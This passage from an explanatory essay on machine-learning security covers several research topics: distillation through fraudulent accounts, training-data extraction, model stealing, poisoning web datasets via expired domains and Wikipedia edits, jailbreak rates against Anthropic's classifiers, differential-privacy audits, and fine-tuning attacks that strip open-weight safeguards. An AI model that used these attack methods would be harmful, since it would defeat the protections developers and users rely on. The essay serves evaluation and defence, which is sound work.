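So far, distillation looks like the larger problem. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges.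 When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company uses them to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Anthropic does not measure how much the copied answers improved the rival models. Still, the figures illustrate the weakness of limits on individual accounts, since they work out to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic has responded by looking for patterns across accounts. That can work better, but Debenedetti's team showed that systems that compare queries from different users can reveal what those users sent.

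### Disclosure and its costs

The researchers told developers about these attacks before the public. Nasr's team noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on July 11, 2023, and realised on July 31 that it was reciting training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow. The fix blocked one method of extraction and may not have been applied everywhere. After publication, a journalist reported in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* that OpenAI's API no longer leaked text, but that a copy of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud service still drifted into random text. The journalist could not confirm that any of it was training data.

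The model-stealing team got OpenAI's permission before extracting the layers and deleted the data afterwards. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable and published once the affected companies had countermeasures in place. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The last layer still has the property that the attack exploits, and the team had already found a version of the attack that works without log-probabilities, though it needs about 15 times as many queries per score. Removing logit bias altogether would stop every version they tested, but they warned that other API settings might leak the same information.

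An earlier paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), described attacks that the maintainers of public datasets needed to know about. The team studied ten large datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, mostly of images. Anyone training on one has to download the images, and by then some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy those names and put up different images. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. Earlier research had found that this share was enough for some poisoning attacks. The paper also described an attack that uses Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of all its articles. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who can predict when Wikipedia will copy an article can change it just beforehand.

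The team informed the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the recommended fix of publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image. The team also added support for checking hashes to the most popular download tool and notified Wikipedia. Checking the hashes blocks attacks through expired domains, but it also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized. It can't establish that an image was trustworthy when the maintainers first listed it, so it doesn't fix the underlying weakness of training on material that nobody has examined.

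In their model-stealing paper, Carlini and colleagues argued for publishing the flaw because it exists whether or not anyone reports it, attackers may find it themselves, and a public record helps developers avoid it in future systems. Another research group had independently discovered the same flaw. Several people had also noticed ChatGPT's response to repeated words in August 2023, without realising that it contained training data.

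Publishing an attack also teaches it to people who would not have worked it out, and some of them will try it on systems that nobody has fixed. The fixes that follow can hurt honest customers, such as those who use logit bias to control a model's output. The arguments for publishing seem strongest when an attack is easy to discover and developers can block it. The fine-tuning attack is a harder case because the team expected it to be difficult to fix when they published it.

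### Measuring how often a safeguard fails

Adaptive attacks have also worked against more recent safeguards. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported breaking twelve published defences for language models, most of which had originally seemed almost impossible to break. Several of Jagielski's frequent co-authors worked on the paper, but he did not.

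One possible reply is to report how much effort people need to break a safeguard instead of claiming that it is unbreakable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, in the area of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that needs little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a second model, which examines the request and the answer together. Anthropic's older system judged them separately, and attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless out of context. The new system depends on Anthropic running the model, so it can't protect a model that people download.

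The company offered rewards to red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. The red-teamers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and each answer scored at least half as high for detail as one from an unprotected model. They then divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries the red-teamers had sent.

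| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The final version went through about 1,736 hours of testing, and the one successful method took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so this result did not depend on blocking large numbers of legitimate users.

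This claim is much more useful than "robust" because it specifies the attackers' goal, their effort and what counts as failure. But the last rate is based on a single event. Even if every query were an independent trial, a 95% confidence interval would run from about one-fortieth of the reported rate to more than five times that rate, a range that includes the previous generation's rate. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

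The rate also depends on who is attacking. Experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although its measured rate was low. Because attackers can reuse a method that works, a low rate per query is a better measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find than of the harm that could follow.

In June 2026, after a jailbreak of Claude Mythos prompted a US government response, Anthropic described the bypass as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and, according to Willison (2026), continued to claim that nobody had found a universal one. When Anthropic restored access to a related model, Claude Fable 5, it published a draft framework for rating jailbreak severity, which could help settle how much a narrow bypass should count as a failure.

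## Testing the claim itself: privacy audits and open-weight safeguards

When red-teamers measure a failure rate, the result covers only the attacks they tried. Differential privacy comes with a mathematical proof that covers every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. But the proof, or the code that implements the method, can contain mistakes. Since 2020, Jagielski and colleagues have attacked models trained with differential privacy to check whether the guarantee holds.

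### From an attack to a bound on ε

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

Training is random, and differential privacy guarantees that one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, often 1 in 100,000. A correct guarantee can still protect very little if ε is large. If a record is equally likely to be in the data or not, an attacker guessing which is true can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, ignoring δ. That is 73% for an ε of 1, 88% for 2 and 98% for 4.

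To test a claimed ε, let S be all the results that lead an attack to answer "the record was there". The probability of S when the record was present is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and its probability when the record was absent is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition then becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, or

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose an attack detects the record in 50% of the models trained with it, and wrongly reports it in 1% of the models trained without it. If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9. If ε were 1, the attack could detect the record in at most 2.7% of the models trained with it.

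The auditor can only estimate these rates, so chance could have inflated the result. If the estimates come from 1,000 models of each kind, standard 95% confidence limits lower the bound from 3.9 to about 3.2. With 100 of each kind, the bound drops to about 2.0. Either bound refutes a claimed ε of 1.

### Auditing private training

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a model with differential privacy. At each step, it calculates how each record in a small batch would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size (clipping), and adds random noise to the total. Adding up the possible leakage from every step gives an ε above 10,000 for an accurate neural network. Better proofs brought this below 10 for the same algorithm, and many people hoped the true leakage was lower still.

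Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) tested differential privacy guarantees in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They trained hundreds of models on a dataset and hundreds more on a copy with a few poisoned records, then measured how reliably an attack could tell the two groups apart. Existing poisoning attacks worked badly because they rely on large changes to the model, which clipping shrinks. One gave a bound of only 0.11 even when training used no noise and so had no privacy guarantee. The team's own attack changed the model in the direction where the genuine records vary least, so even a small change was easier to detect.

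On a shopping dataset where ε was proved to be at most 4, the team used the new attack to show that it was at least 0.46. Ordinary membership inference gave a lower bound of 0.04. Most of the team's measurements were within a factor of about 12 of the proved value, so the team concluded that nobody could expect better proofs to lower ε more than a thousandfold again, as earlier improvements had.

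The size of the experiment also limits what an audit can find. With 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, even a perfect attack can show only that ε is at least 4.54. Jagielski and colleagues compared auditing to codebreaking, which informs the design of codes. They did not propose measuring privacy by experiment alone, because "it's hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks".

Two years later, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), including Jagielski, proved a published privacy guarantee false in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. The guarantee was for a new training method that had reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. To audit it, they trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. Their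 attack classified 4,922 of the models trained with the extra digit, and 174 of those trained without it, as having trained on it.

Only the ratio of an attack's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate matters for ε, so an attack that misses 95% of cases can still disprove a privacy claim. After a very strict allowance for chance, Tramèr and colleagues found that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. They said 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

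The cause was a programming error. The code corrected for the batch size twice, so the noise it added was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The method's developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model considerably less accurate. The auditors knew of two similar mistakes in other code for private training.

A failed attack would not have shown that the method was private. Differential privacy is a claim about every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible attack, whereas an audit tests one attack on one pair, or at most a few. A single counterexample refutes the claim, but establishing an upper limit on ε requires a correct proof and a program that matches it.

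### Making audits cheaper and tighter

Earlier privacy audits needed thousands of training runs because they made no assumptions about the algorithm and had to observe very rare outcomes directly. That many runs is impractical for a large language model. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, again including Jagielski, 2023) reduced the number to two. DP-SGD adds noise that follows a bell curve, and knowing this shape let the auditors estimate the average and spread from a modest sample, then calculate how likely the extremes were. They also inspected every update during training, so each run provided many observations.

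This made it possible to catch small errors. In one test, the stated ε was 1.27, but the code used too little noise, so the true value was 1.57. The new audit detected the violation, while the older methods missed it even when the true value was 2.17. But Nasr and colleagues warn that the new audit would probably miss an error in how the program picks records for each batch.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) then reduced the number of training runs needed to one. The auditor prepares many test records, known as canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ones were included and may skip the doubtful cases. Under differential privacy with negligible δ, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so too many correct guesses refute the claim.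 If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, for instance, ε is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence.

The hard part was proving that many coin flips in one run are almost as good as many separate runs, because the canaries all influence the same model and so the guesses are not independent. The proof has to allow for extreme kinds of dependence that real training probably never produces, which weakens the bound. In an idealised example with a true ε of 4.38, the method could show only that ε was at least 2.675. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines this limit and notes that for some algorithms, one-run audits do not seem to become exact even with unlimited data.

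These audits assume an auditor who can watch training. An outsider normally sees only the finished model. Audits under that restriction found much less leakage, partly because the attacks were weak. The 2020 team had noticed that leakage was highest when every model started from the same parameters. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting point, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the worst starting point they could construct. The table compares results for models trained on CIFAR-10 images.

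| Audit | What the auditor can do | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Watch and influence every update | 8 | 7.09 |
| Steinke and colleagues | The same, but with one training run | 8 | 3.5 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Add one image and see the final model | 8 | about 1.6 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Choose the starting parameters and see the final model | 10 | 4.96 |

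The first three rows concern the same guarantee, but the results range from 1.6 to 7.09. Someone who saw only the third row might have thought the noise was excessive and reduced it.

Programming errors remain a practical problem. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) points out that modern privacy software chains together many components, which makes it hard to audit from inputs and outputs alone. It proposes a "privacy debugger" for developers to use while writing code.

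### When a strong attack finds little

Most language models have no differential privacy guarantee, so membership inference provides some of the main evidence about how much they leak. Earlier attacks on large models had often done no better than guessing, and it was unclear whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), including Jagielski, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. This let them use one of the strongest known attacks, which, like the attack on distilled models, compares the target with imitation models. They used 128 of these.

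The attack's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With ordinary training, where the model sees each text once, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made the attack more successful. For one model trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

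The attack was more accurate on the texts it ranked highest. Of the top 1,000, 713 were training texts, compared with about 500 for guessing. But the models would hardly ever reproduce them. Even for the easiest one to extract, an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easy a text was to detect and how easy it was to extract.

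These results are reassuring about membership inference against ordinary web text that a model has seen once. They don't show that language models leak little in general, since Nasr's team extracted thousands of passages from ChatGPT. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recites its training text has to test for that separately. The study puts an upper limit on what weaker attacks of this kind could achieve on such models, but a better attack might find more.

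### Safeguards built into open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so its developer cannot rely on filters, account bans or query limits. The safeguard has to be in the parameters, where ordinary refusal training is easy to remove. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which appeared at ICLR in 2025, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), including Jagielski, examined two safeguards meant to be harder to remove. They chose these two partly because the safeguards' developers had stated clear threat models.

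RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representation of harmful material resembles random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) begins in a similar way, then trains the model to withstand simulated attacks. Its developers aimed to remove knowledge useful for weapons and, in tests with 28 attacks, reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of further training. They measured success with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security on which guessing scores 25%.

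Qi and colleagues first repeated the original tests. The RepNoise tests had always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. When the team shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the original result was within the range they found. But in two attack settings, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no safeguard.

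TAR had the same problem. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biology score only to about 45%. Over five runs, all three attacks reached a best score above 60%, close to the original model's score.

Five runs can give a very different result from one because each run is another chance for the defence to fail. If a defence stops 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops five in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance that it fails at least once is therefore 67% over five attempts and 89% over ten.

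Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had studied this effect in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They called it the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Some defences for image classifiers add random noise to each image, so the result can vary when the same image is submitted again. An attacker can resubmit an image until the classifier errs. If the classifier is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. With fixed noise, the classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help.

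Lucas and colleagues therefore advised developers to avoid randomness where possible. For two of the three defences they tested, holding the noise constant barely changed how well the defence withstood a standard attack. For the third, accuracy under attack dropped from 88% to 67%, but alternating between just two noise patterns raised it to 83%.

The developer of an open-weight model can't use this remedy, because the attacker runs the training and controls its randomness. The developer also doesn't see the failed attempts. Evaluators can at least repeat each attack and report the worst result, but TAR's headline figure was an average over the 28 attacks. One common, inexpensive kind of training had already broken TAR in its developers' own tests, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so it barely affected the average.

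### What TAR removed and what it left

The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions before anyone attacked it, so it appeared to have already lost its hazardous knowledge. The standard test score is based only on which answer letter the model rates most likely. When Qi and colleagues gave the unmodified model the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%.

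TAR's developers then released a second version, after finding biology texts in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The change of format no longer raised the model's score. But the corrected model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. On one test, the share rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of the model's earlier refusal training.

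The second version regained most of its biology score after further training on the data its developers had used to preserve other abilities, which should not have taught it anything hazardous. RepNoise largely failed after training on 100 harmless examples. Both methods seem to have suppressed knowledge without removing it. Cooper and colleagues drew this distinction between suppression and removal for unlearning in general in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

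Qi and colleagues acknowledge that later versions may do better and that such methods may already make attacks harder in some cases. The methods could also stop ordinary users from removing a safeguard by accident. These would be real benefits, but a few extra training runs on a model this small take little compute. Once one person has removed the safeguard, they can also publish the altered model, so the difficulty for the average attacker matters less than the difficulty for the most determined one. Researchers re-testing open-weight defences in 2026 have continued to find some that fail when attackers vary the further training.

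A more promising approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025; ICLR 2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, over ten times as much as earlier defences, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, as Shumailov's team had predicted. The method also can't help with a model that has already trained on the material.

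### Claiming only what was tested

Qi's team recommends that developers limit their claims to the attacks they have tested, and offers the rating of safes as a model. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert using a specified set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks, but a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

A comparable claim for an open-weight model would list the kinds of modification that evaluators tried, the data and computing power they had, and how many times they repeated each attack. It would also give the worst result and how much the attack reduced the model's ordinary abilities. The test of Constitutional Classifiers++ came close to this for a hosted system by reporting the red-teamers' hours and queries. Resisting a break-in for 15 minutes can be enough for a safe because a guard or the police may arrive.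 But nobody will interrupt a person who has downloaded a model, so a rating for open weights would have to measure the total resources an attacker needs rather than time alone.
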